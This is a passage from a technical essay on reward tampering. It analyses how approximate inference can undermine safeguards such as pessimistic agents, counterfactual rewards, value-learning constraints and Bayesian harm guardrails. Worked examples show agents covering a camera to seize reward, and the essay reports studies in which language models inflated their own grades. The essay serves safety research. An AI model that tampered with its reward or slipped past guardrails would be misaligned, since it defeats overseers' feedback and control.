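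Such a high β limits how boldly the agent can act. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would be useful. They expect it to outdo a human mentor because people often overlook patterns that are 99% certain to be real. Patterns with only a one-in-ten-million chance of not being real are presumably much rarer.

They concede that their agent is tractable only with very simple model classes, but hope that approximations will preserve the results in practice, or perhaps even in theory. They expect their agent to benefit when researchers find good heuristics for Bayesian reasoning.

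I think the hope is reasonable for the argument in the appendix but weak for the theorem. The appendix's argument requires only two models that each hold a substantial share of the posterior, and a good approximation should keep both. The theorem requires a separate μ_E for every event that might matter, and in the numerical example μ_E has a prior weight of one in 100,000. In a variational method that minimizes the reverse KL divergence, dropping a model with that weight raises the divergence by only about 0.00001 nats. An ensemble of independent posterior draws would need about 300,000 members for a 95% chance of including the μ_E for a single event. Researchers usually judge heuristics for Bayesian reasoning by how well they predict, and models this improbable contribute almost nothing to prediction.

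Designers could instead add the catastrophic models by hand, for example one that predicts zero reward after anything unlike the training record. The agent would then depend on a method for recognizing unfamiliar situations. Too much caution is safer than too little, but it can make the agent useless. With enough catastrophic models, every plan has a worst case of zero, and the agent leaves every action to the mentor.

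### When the agent can no longer run the test

Designers can also stop an agent from testing the hypotheses by no longer showing it its rewards, provided the agent knows this. The agent still tries to maximize the reward it would have received, but it can no longer learn anything from the slip of paper, because both hypotheses now predict the same observations whatever it does.

This agent does best by optimizing the weighted average of the two hypotheses for as long as it runs. The same calculation was a mistake for the planner that averages without expecting to learn, because it ignored the test. In the 100-step example, this agent therefore changes plans at the same values of p as that planner, 0.4 and about 0.91.

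An error in p makes no difference unless it moves p across one of the two thresholds. If the exact value is 0.1, the agent works whether it has stored 0, 0.1 or 0.3. If an approximation has stored 0.5, the agent splits its effort, which is worth 72.5 under the exact beliefs, compared with 80 for working. An agent that still saw its rewards would learn which hypothesis was right after one step of splitting, but this agent no longer sees them, so it repeats the mistake for as long as it runs.

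The weight can also drift if the designers retrain the agent's network on its other observations, and no later reward would push it back.

The stored weight matters more when the agent is more capable. If a more capable agent could earn 0.99 per step on the signal hypothesis and 0.79 on the world-state hypothesis by splitting, it would split whenever p exceeded 5%. It would still do nearly all its work, but it would also guard a card in front of the camera, with no natural limit on the resources it used to do so.

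In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse a related design in which the agent optimizes a counterfactual reward function. The designers choose a fixed safe policy, and the agent pursues the reward function that would have been in place if it had followed that policy. The agent doesn't have to follow the policy itself.

They illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent visits, but the agent can also change it directly by stepping on certain squares. A standard reinforcement learner changes the function so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, then collects both. The counterfactual agent collects diamonds, because it reasons that the user would have switched the reward to diamonds if it had gone to the user and stayed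 there.

The guarantee assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the world, provides no information about how the world works, and scores only the state of the world. Under these assumptions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the actual reward function is to learn more about the counterfactual one. An agent might still interrogate its user forcefully to find out what the user wants.

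In the box-and-camera case, a safe policy would leave the lens clear. The counterfactual record then contains only normal operation, and the odds between the two hypotheses stay at their prior value. If a hypothesis's weight is distorted, the distortion therefore lasts as long as it does in an agent that sees no rewards.

The design also needs a model that separates what happened from what would have happened. If an approximate model lets the actual camera reading affect its estimate of the counterfactual one, covering the lens raises the estimate, and the agent again has a reason to tamper. A constant error, such as always overstating the counterfactual reading by 0.1, is less serious because covering the lens then gains the agent nothing.

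### Planning against several possible reward functions

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward function designers write as evidence of what the designers want. Designers usually have particular training situations in mind, so a reward function that works there may mislead the agent on new types of terrain. The agent infers which true objectives could have led the designers to choose this reward function for those situations, and plans cautiously wherever those objectives differ.

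The inference assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good results in training. The only assumption that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, makes about the space of true rewards is that the agent has a prior over it and can feasibly compute an approximate posterior.

Suppose the designers wrote "reward is the number the camera reads". The box and the camera always agreed in training, so this choice would have served the designers equally well whether they cared about the box or the camera reading. The choice is therefore not evidence for either objective, and the agent keeps its prior odds. The agent also sees no true rewards after training, so it can't use a slip of paper to find out which objective is correct.

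The agent can draw several reward functions from its approximate posterior and choose the plan with the best worst case among them. If the signal objective has probability p = 0.6, the chance that all ten of ten draws are that objective is 0.6%, and in that case the agent seizes. If the approximation has inflated p to 0.98, the chance is 82%. If all ten draws are the world-state objective, the agent works. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the safeguard fails if the world-state hypothesis is lost, but not if the signal hypothesis is.

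Inverse reward design has a further weakness. The agent never observes the true rewards, so their scale isn't fixed. Adding the same constant to every reward in a fixed-length task doesn't change which plan a reward function favours, but it can change which reward function gives the worst case. Suppose the sampler returns the signal objective with 1 subtracted from every step. Over 100 steps, working, splitting and seizing are then worth −20, −5 and 0 under that objective, and still 80, 70 and 20 under the world-state objective. The signal objective now gives the worst case for every plan, and seizing has the best worst case, so the agent tampers even though the sample contains both objectives with reasonable weights.

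*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several versions of the cautious planner, one of which avoids this error by comparing rewards with a reference point. If the reference is a full run of ordinary work, working scores 0 under both objectives. Splitting scores 15 under the signal objective and −10 under the world-state objective, while seizing scores 20 and −60. The added constant cancels out, and working once again has the best worst case.

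The planner can take the worst case separately at each state or over a whole plan. Consider a plan that switches the camera off for 50 steps while the agent works, then fixes a card in front of it for another 50. The two halves earn 0 and 50 under the signal objective, and 40 and 10 under the world-state objective. Both totals are 50, so the worst case for the whole plan is 50, but adding up the worst reward at each step gives only 10. The state-by-state method is never less cautious than the whole-plan method, because it allows the true objective to change from step to step.

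### Reward as evidence about value

An agent might avoid tampering if it took reward as evidence about something else it valued. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) defends this view of reward as an account of natural minds. It compares reward to retinal signals, which we use as evidence of how far away an object is. A manufactured reward is then like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source.

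He claims that a Bayesian agent of this kind eventually learns what is valuable if its model is well specified and its evidence is not systematically misleading. A simpler learner that adjusts its estimates after each reward needs a reward signal that is correct on average. If healthy eating matters but the signal tracks sugar, the learner doesn't converge on the right values.

An agent with coherent beliefs can't expect to shift them in a particular direction by choosing what to look at. For example, deciding to open the fridge gives you no evidence about whether there is milk inside, although looking inside does. Approximation adds another problem because an approximate agent may lack this coherence if it uses one model to predict its rewards and another to interpret them.

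For example, suppose the agent plans to put a paper marked 1 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. Its model of the equipment correctly predicts a reading of 1. Its model of value treats any reading as 99% likely to be accurate, because the approximation no longer links the paper to the camera's reliability. The agent therefore expects to reach a world it would rate at about 0.99, although it has enough information to know that the world's value would still be 0.4.

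Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose a constraint that would rule this plan out. Their agent keeps two sets of beliefs about each state s:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will receive reward r in that state.
- C(r | s) is the probability that r is what the state is truly worth, averaged over the agent's beliefs about the true utility function.

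The agent may take an action only if B and C agree exactly on every reward, in every state the action might lead to.

They show why this matters with a chess agent that has two candidate utility functions. Losing is worth −1 on the first, which has probability 2/3, and 1 on the second, which has probability 1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 on both. Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. The report makes the second utility function appear to be the correct one, so the agent values this plan at 1. An unconstrained agent values every action as an ordinary reward maximizer does. With the constraint, the expected value of losing is −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

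Their theorem states that the agent values each permitted action by its current beliefs about utility and gains nothing by altering the evidence. In a small simulation with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, an ordinary agent always chose a state where its sensor reported the maximum. For the constrained agent, usually only the states with an accurate sensor were permitted.

In the box-and-camera example, suppose C assigns 90% probability to a utility function that values the number on the box and 10% to one that values the camera reading. If the agent covers the lens with a paper marked 1 while the box shows 0.4, C assigns a 10% probability to the state being worth 1, but B assigns a 100% probability to a reward of 1. Because these probabilities differ, the agent is not allowed to cover the lens.

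If an approximation removes the camera's utility function from C, the disagreement grows and the action remains forbidden. If it removes the box's utility function, B and C agree that covering the lens yields 1 and is worth 1, so the agent is allowed to cover the lens and does so. The theorem still holds, because its guarantee is relative to the agent's current beliefs about value.

Data can't easily repair C. Everitt and Hutter suggest extracting it from B using a few trusted states, in which the observed reward is known to equal the true one. Two well-chosen states were enough in their simulation. But if the number on the box is the true value, the camera's reading matches the box in every trusted state. Trusted states therefore can't determine how to divide the weight between the two utility functions, and the designers have to supply the division as a prior.

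Everitt and Hutter also ask how sensitive their results are when B and C match only approximately. Two separately trained networks will rarely agree exactly, so enforcing the constraint literally would leave a practical agent unable to act. The designers would have to allow some tolerance.

A small tolerance does little damage in the one-step setting that the theorem covers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and B and C never differ by more than 0.02 in the probability they give to any set of rewards, the agent's value for an action can exceed its value under C by at most 0.02. The gains could add up over many steps, and Everitt and Hutter leave the extension to sequences of actions as an open problem.

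Everitt and colleagues found that agents that learn the intended reward function directly from user-provided data depend on the prior in a similar way. These agents never observe the intended rewards, so they can't learn from experience how the data relate to those rewards. The designer has to specify that relationship. For instance, the designer might use a model that assumes the user behaves roughly rationally, but that model doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with.

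In a later report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) warn against reading too much into Bayesian results when dealing with practical agents. They expect more intelligent agents to come closer to the Bayesian ideal. Coming closer may restore the coherence these designs need, but it would not correct a prior that gives too little weight to the box.

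### Bounding the probability of harm

A separate program could check each action before the agent takes it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues study guardrails that reject an action when its estimated probability of causing harm exceeds a threshold. Since nobody knows which theory of the world is correct, they look for an estimate that is unlikely to be lower than the true probability.

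One analogy for the guardrail's problem is a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Acting on the most alarming forecast is always safe, but some members may hold implausible theories, so the guardrail takes each theory's posterior probability into account.

One of their methods picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and uses that theory's forecast. They prove that, with enough independent observations from a fixed source, this forecast is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The other method, which doesn't need independent observations, ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest forecast of harm among the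 theories it keeps. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the forecast is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step.

Bengio and colleagues apply this to a pair of theories much like the box and the camera. In one theory, the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other, it is 1 when the equipment has recorded harm. The odds between them stay constant while the recorder works, and a recorder failure counts against the theory of actual harm. Bengio and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect the correct theory to prevail. With a small enough α, though, the set probably keeps both theories until the recorder first fails. If tampering with the recorder is harmful under the theory of actual harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt.

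The theorem for independent observations doesn't cover this pair, because it assumes that any two theories predict different data.

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of causing harm but would also hide the harm from the recorder, so the risk is 1% under the recorded-harm theory. The guardrail rejects any action with a risk above 5%.

| Weight on the recorded-harm theory | Average forecast | Forecast of the theory with the highest product | Highest forecast in the set, α = 0.001 |
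|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 36.6% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.98 | 2.8% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.995 | 1.4% | 1% | 90% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If an approximation inflates the probability of the recorded-harm theory from 0.6 to 0.98, the plain average no longer blocks the action, but both cautious methods still do. At 0.995 only the set blocks it, and if the approximation drops the theory of actual harm, no method does. An error towards the theory of actual harm leaves the action blocked in every column.

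Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulation where exact inference was possible. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action's average reward depended on ten known features and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, which gave 1,024 candidate theories. Any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so seeking reward conflicted with safety.

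Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the results depended heavily on α. The guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was near 1, and the agent often blew up; when α was near 0, it rejected almost everything and the agent earned little reward. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

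The theoretical guarantee requires α to be at the cautious end of that range. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a 1% tolerance for failure, α has to be below about 0.00001. A realistic class would contain far more theories, so the true one would have a much smaller prior and α would have to be smaller still. The simulation gave every guardrail an exact posterior, so it didn't measure how approximation affects them.

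To make the bounds practical, Bengio and colleagues suggest using a neural network trained to estimate the posterior quickly and another search procedure to find cautious theories. They also suggest working with partial theories, much as people tell stories about what could go wrong without describing the whole world. They note that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

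One suggestion is to sample theories at a low temperature. Cooling the posterior would tend to delete the minority theory, but the procedure could instead cool the product of posterior probability and predicted harm. When the recorded-harm theory has a posterior weight of 0.98, this product is 0.0098 for that theory and 0.018 for the actual-harm theory. Sampling in proportion to these products draws the actual-harm theory 65% of the time, and cooling to a temperature of 0.1 raises this to 99.8%. The method still can't find a theory that the trained network has stopped generating.

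They leave open how to correct for errors in a learned estimator. Random errors in its harm forecasts would mostly make the guardrail somewhat too strict or too lax. An agent that searches for high-reward actions may also learn to choose the ones whose harm the estimator understates.

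## How to test whether the uncertainty has survived

The pessimistic agent and the constrained value learner both fail if an approximation drops the world-state hypothesis. Anyone who relies on such a design has to check whether the agent still holds both hypotheses, and watching it work isn't enough to tell.

### One record, six explanations

An agent may complete all 100 steps of the example without picking up the slip of paper for several reasons. Its models may be unable to represent the signal hypothesis, or an approximation may have moved all the weight to the world-state hypothesis. It may hold both hypotheses but no longer connect the result of the test with the paper to the reward for seizing, as happened with some factorized beliefs. Its planner may put no value on learning, or may plan for the worst case. Or the agent may expect to lose more reward by running the test than it would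 gain from the result.

| Why the agent never tests | What to do | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Its models cannot represent the signal hypothesis | Ask a copy to predict rewards with the lens covered, then refit it on data in which reward follows the paper | Predictions follow the box before and after refitting |
| An approximation has collapsed onto the world-state hypothesis | The same | Predictions follow the box before refitting and the paper afterwards |
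| Its beliefs no longer link the paper to seizing | Ask what seizing would pay if the paper had brought a reward of 1 | The answer stays at the average, which is 0.28 at p = 0.1 |
| Its planner puts no value on learning | Offer a lasting choice between two doors, only one of which pays, and a look behind them that takes one step | It opens a door without looking |
| It is pessimistic | Offer a lasting choice between a certain 0.5 per step and a lever that probably pays 1 but may pay 0.2 | It takes the certain 0.5 |
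| The test costs too much | Lengthen the run | It starts to test |

The checks work best in this order. For example, an agent that plans with a single model also opens a door without looking, but the prediction check will already have identified it. A pessimistic agent does look, because looking leads it to the rewarded door, whichever one that is. The doors and the lever are unrelated to the camera, so they test the planner without teaching the agent anything about its reward channel.

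Causes can also combine. Lengthening the run won't make a pessimistic agent test, even if the original run was also too short for the test to be worthwhile. An unchanged result therefore rules out a cause only if the earlier checks came out normal.

The engineer should use copies of the agent for any check that involves covering the lens. A reward received while the lens is covered gives the agent the same evidence as its own test would, so an agent that learned from the check could go straight from doing its task to seizing control of its reward.

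### Predictions with the lens covered

In a simulator, the engineer can put a number on the box and a different one on the paper. An agent that gives the signal hypothesis probability p should predict an average reward of

(1 − p) × number on the box + p × number on the paper

Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1. An agent that gives the signal hypothesis a probability of p = 0.1 should expect a reward of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46, while an agent that has dropped that hypothesis predicts 0.4.

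This measurement needs to be very precise near the threshold for testing. The exact agent works at p = 1%, where it predicts 0.406, and tests at p = 2%, where it predicts 0.412. If a network's predictions for unfamiliar scenes are typically off by 0.05, an estimate of p from one scene will be off by about eight percentage points.

Changing the number on the paper while the box stays the same helps distinguish belief in the signal hypothesis from confusion about an unfamiliar object. If the agent is only confused, a blank sheet should shift its prediction about as much as a sheet marked 1. If it assigns the signal hypothesis a 10% probability, its prediction should rise by 0.1 as the number on the paper goes from 0 to 1.

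For agents that don't predict rewards, the engineer can train a separate classifier to read the box and the camera from the agent's internal features, as suggested earlier for the CoinRun agent. But the classifier could show only that the agent represents the difference between the two, not that it has any belief about which number determines reward.

### Why single predictions are not enough

An agent can correctly predict the reward from each action and still have lost the uncertainty between hypotheses that makes testing them worthwhile. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is fair, and the other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. The correct forecast for a single toss of either coin is 50% heads. Over two tosses, the fair coin has a 25% chance of producing each of the four possible sequences,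 while the other has a 50% chance of two heads and a 50% chance of two tails.

Someone who wants as many heads as possible in 100 tosses should toss the $ coin first, keep it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the £ coin. This yields 74.75 heads on average, compared with 50 from the £ coin alone. Forecasts for single tosses can't lead to this plan, because they are the same for both coins. The slip of paper is like the $ coin because one result settles what later rewards will be.

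*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) extends the example to K actions. All but one give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the last always gives 1 or always gives 0. An agent that relies only on single predictions, even perfect ones, can't tell the last action from the others and needs on the order of K steps to find it.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove this point formally in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. In the simplest case, two coin tosses always match, but nobody knows whether both will be heads or both tails. A player calls each toss in advance and wins 1 if exactly one call is right. Calling one head and one tail always wins. A player who correctly gives each toss a 50% chance of heads, but treats the tosses as independent, expects 0.5 from every pair of calls and so does no better than by guessing.

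Accurate joint predictions, meaning forecasts of several outcomes together, do guarantee good decisions. Wen and colleagues prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that chooses by its joint forecast loses on average at most √(2 × error), where the error is the forward KL divergence from the exact forecast. They also bound the regret of an approximate Thompson sampler on K actions with rewards of 0 or 1:

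regret after T steps ≤ √(½ × K × T × ln K) + (K ÷ √(2τ) + √(2ε)) × T

Here τ is the number of rounds of outcomes the agent forecasts together, and ε is the largest error allowed in those forecasts. The first term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling. The second term grows with every step, but its growth rate falls towards zero as τ increases and ε decreases.

The guarantee is weak for an agent with a small p. Passing up the test at p = 0.1 loses 1.73 points out of a possible 100, or 0.0173 on a scale from 0 to 1. To rule out a loss of that size, the joint error must be below about 0.00015 nats. A fairly good joint score therefore protects against large mistakes but doesn't show that the agent would run this test.

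An engineer can measure the link directly by asking the agent for the probability that the paper and seizing would both pay 1. At p = 0.1 the exact answer is 0.1, while an agent that treats the two as independent gives 0.01. If the agent can't answer questions about pairs, the engineer can ask about the paper, let a copy of the agent update on a reward of 1, and then ask the copy about seizing. Another theorem of Wen and colleagues supports this shortcut by showing that an agent that updates stored parameters without keeping its data can go on making good single predictions only if those parameters retain nearly all the relevant joint information.

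### How common methods score

The Neural Testbed generates simple classification problems from a network with random weights. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled points, then forecasts the labels of new points one at a time and in groups of ten. Osband and colleagues measured the error of both kinds of forecast relative to the forecasts of someone who knew the generating network.

| Method | Error on single predictions | Error on ten predictions together |
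|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational approximation | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel (a network that generates other networks' weights) | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with fixed random priors | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods perform almost equally well on single predictions. On joint predictions, the ordinary ensemble, dropout and the variational approximation do about as well as a single network, although developers use all three to represent uncertainty. Langevin sampling does best but takes orders of magnitude more computation.

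The joint scores also predict how well the methods make decisions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) used several of the methods to choose among 1,000 actions for 50,000 steps. Performance correlated at 0.73 with the quality of joint predictions and at −0.01 with the quality of single predictions. These correlations come from repeated runs of only six methods, so the data points are not fully independent. On a separate set of reinforcement learning tasks, ordinary ensembles behaved much like one network, while ensembles with random priors explored far better. None of these tasks involves a reward channel either.

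An alternative that needs less computation is the epinet, a small network that Osband and colleagues attach to an existing one. It takes the larger network's features and a random list of numbers as input, and its output changes with the list. Keeping the same list for several inputs produces one coherent set of predictions, much as one ensemble member would. On the testbed, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100, though it was less than twice the size of one member. But if the larger network's features no longer distinguish the box from the camera reading, an epinet that receives only those features can't distinguish them either.

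For the box and the camera, the choice of test cases matters as much as the method. A joint score on ten steps of normal operation cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, because they agree on all ten. Osband and colleagues had a similar problem with photographs, because the labels of ten random pictures are nearly independent, so they built each batch from two pictures, repeated several times. The equivalent batch here would contain steps with the paper up and steps of seizing.

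The engineer also needs many simulated worlds, including some in which reward follows the camera. Suppose 10% of them are like that, and an approximation has shrunk p, the agent's probability that reward follows the camera, from 10% to 1%. In a world where reward follows the box, the shrunken belief scores better than the exact one, with a loss of 0.01 nats instead of 0.11. Where reward follows the camera, its loss is 4.61 instead of 2.30. The engineer can see that the approximation has made the agent's beliefs worse only by averaging over both kinds of world, which gives a loss of 0.47 for the shrunken belief and 0.33 for the exact one.

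### Changing the price and the horizon

An agent's predictions show what it believes. To test whether its planner uses those beliefs, the engineer can add a penalty or a bonus for picking up the paper and find the size at which the agent's choice changes. The figures below come from the 100-step example and assume that the agent can't undo a seizure.

| Agent | Price at 100 steps | Price at 1,000 steps |
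|---|---|---|
| Exact, p = 10% | Pays up to 1.73 | Pays up to 19.73 |
| Exact, p = 1% | Needs a payment of 0.10 | Pays up to 1.70 |
| Averages without expecting to learn, p = 10% | Needs a payment of 0.25 | Needs a payment of 0.25 |
| Pessimistic, or certain of the world-state hypothesis | Needs a payment of 0.30 | Needs a payment of 0.30 |

Only the exact agents' prices change with the horizon. At 100 steps, the other prices are so close together that a small measurement error could cause one to be mistaken for another, so lengthening the run is more informative than subsidizing the paper.

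If the agent can undo a seizure and the fee is above 0.27, the exact agent at p = 10% tests by seizing for one step instead of using the paper. An engineer who recorded only whether it used the paper would wrongly conclude that the fee had stopped it from testing.

The run length at which an agent starts testing gives a second estimate of p. With no fee, the exact agent tests when the run is longer than 1.5 × (1 − p) ÷ p steps, so it starts at 14 steps when p = 10% and at 149 when p = 1%. If an agent's predictions imply p = 10% but it doesn't test until the run reaches 149 steps, its planner isn't making full use of the agent's beliefs.

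### Training on situations that separate the goals

Retraining a copy of an agent can show whether the agent is able to learn a distinction that its original data never required. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many separating situations this takes, using three grid worlds where a mouse learns to navigate a maze. In the first, the mouse earns reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most levels of the third world have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful, but a few have 10 keys and 3 chests.

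They varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the unintended one. The share ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested each agent only on levels that separated the two goals.

Standard training draws levels at random from this mixture. In the corner and key tasks, agents pursued the wrong goal until separating levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish task, 1% was enough. In an earlier experiment with CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels prevented the problem.

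A theorem in the paper explains why levels that separate the rival hypotheses may not help if they are rare. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and training stops with an average score within 0.01 of the best possible. If separating levels make up at most 1% of training, an agent can fail all of them and still be within that margin.

The alternative is to train on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is away from the corner, so the program selects more of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within 0.01 of the best score on any mixture of levels.

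In the corner task, every regret-based method tested worked when 1% of levels were separating levels. The strongest combination could edit levels and was given the best possible score for each, and it worked in all three tasks at every share of separating levels above zero. When the program wasn't given the best possible scores, it estimated each one from the highest score the agent had achieved on that level. In the key task, agents rarely scored well on separating levels by chance, so the program underestimated regret on those levels, and the method that edited levels did worse than standard training.

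All of this assumes that the reward is reliable in the separating levels, which may not be true in the example of the box and the camera. If reward arrives through the camera even when paper covers the lens, an agent that works earns 0.8 per step when it could have earned 1 by covering the lens. The program would measure a regret of 0.2 per step, select more levels where the paper and lens are easy to reach, and train the agent to cover the camera.

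The designers could have the simulator use the number on the box as the reward instead. This would favour the world-state hypothesis over the camera hypothesis, though not over a signal hypothesis extended to include the simulator's own record of the box. Either reward works for diagnosis. If the retrained copy learns to treat the box and the camera differently, its models could represent the distinction, but the original data had given it no reason to do so.

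### Tampering without a hypothesis about reward

Two recent experiments show why we can't conclude that an agent holds the signal hypothesis just because it tampers.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to judge the tone of film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, an external score set the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In a third, the model's grade was its reward.

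When the grade set the reward, the models soon gave themselves nearly full marks. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the average external score by about 0.92. The gap was already about 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Both conditions used the same prompts, so the rest probably came from tying the reward to the grade. One Llama model largely stopped summarizing, and its external score fell to about 0.05, compared with 0.20 under external grading. A Mistral model inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of its answers right.

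The result shows that this training setup produces tampering, but not whether the models represented the fact that their grades set their reward. Policy-gradient training would make high grades more common even in a model that had no idea why they led to reward. Neither model had to run a test, because a high grade was always available and always increased the reward.

A follow-up test could reverse the rule without notice so that low grades earned reward. A model acting on a hypothesis about its reward might change its behavior after a few surprising results, while one with a trained habit would probably need many updates. The method may be less reliable with more capable systems, since Africa and Ting note that frontier models are getting better at recognizing when someone is evaluating them.

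In the second experiment, agents tampered even though tampering instead of doing the task earned them less reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used PPO to train agents in a grid world where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for the goal, the agents earned reward by relieving three internal needs, which grew over time. Total relief in an episode could not exceed 0.75, because that was the total need at the start. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero.

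Without the reset action, 71 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 2 of 80 with it. In a second grid world, 20 of 20 runs learned the task without the action and 0 of 20 with it.

This is weak evidence that the agents preferred the signal to the task. Metoyer calculated that the best plan was to use the reset once or twice and still reach the goal. On every layout checked, such a plan earned at least 1.46, while the trained agents earned about 0.7. The agents' choices were also close to random. A policy that picks uniformly among the seven actions would press reset on 14% of steps, and the agents' typical rates ranged from 6% to 27%.

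In a simplified grid, the best plan stops using the reset when the penalty for it exceeds 0.0114. Of 20 training runs at each penalty, 1 learned the task with no penalty, 3 at a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 at penalties of 0.1 and 1. The success rate therefore rose sharply somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, a range that includes the calculated threshold. Metoyer tried no penalties within that range, so the location of the change is uncertain by a factor of ten. The best plan solves the task at all four settings, but the agents mostly failed at the two lower ones. Agents can evidently change their behaviour near the predicted penalty without making the calculation behind the prediction.

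Metoyer suggests that nearly random behaviour already collected most of the available relief, and that these frequent rewards outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments didn't test that explanation. They also gave the agents nothing to be uncertain about, because relief and the goal both gave reward. PPO doesn't keep probabilities over explanations of reward either, so neither experiment can show whether an approximation preserved or destroyed uncertainty about the reward.

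### The missing experiment

To test whether the uncertainty has survived, an experiment could give every agent the same two hypotheses and change only the method of inference. A small grid world with a box, a camera, a task and a slip of paper would be enough. Reward would depend on the box in half the runs and on the camera in the other half. Exact inference would take little computation because the agent's belief can only be p before the test and 0 or 1 after it.

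The hypotheses have to be stored in a form that the approximations can distort. The earlier predictor, with coefficients u for the box and v for the camera reading, would work because a factorized approximation can't represent both of its hypotheses.

Every agent would use a planner that looks ahead and can change course after the test. Each would have 100 steps and couldn't undo a seizure. The calculations for the worked example then predict the following behaviour:

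| Method of inference | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Works | Tests | Tests |
| Most probable model | Works | Works | Seizes |
| Blended predictor | Works | Works | Splits |
| Factorized, reverse KL, peaks of equal shape | Works | Works | Seizes |
| Ten independent draws, kept separate | Tests in 10% of runs | Tests in 65% of runs | Tests in 99% of runs |

With 100 runs per cell, an estimate of a true 65% rate would have a standard error of about five percentage points. The researchers should record the agent's stored p, its joint predictions, its first test and any seizure without a test. Until the agent receives a reward that separates the hypotheses, it should behave the same whichever one is true, and any difference would indicate a coding error.

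Metoyer's experiments suggest some further precautions. Comparison runs without the paper would show whether the agents can do the task, and runs with random actions would show how often the paper goes up by accident. The researchers should also set their predictions in advance. Metoyer did so, and 9 of 23 predictions failed, including one that agents would keep tampering when the penalty was 0.1.

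A second stage would keep the grid world and the planner but replace the supplied hypotheses with trained networks. Suppose that at p = 10% an agent with ten independent draws tests in about 65% of runs, as predicted, but an agent with ten trained networks tests in only 20%. The shortfall would come from training, and the covered-lens predictions would show whether the networks had failed to learn the signal hypothesis or had all converged on the same hypothesis.
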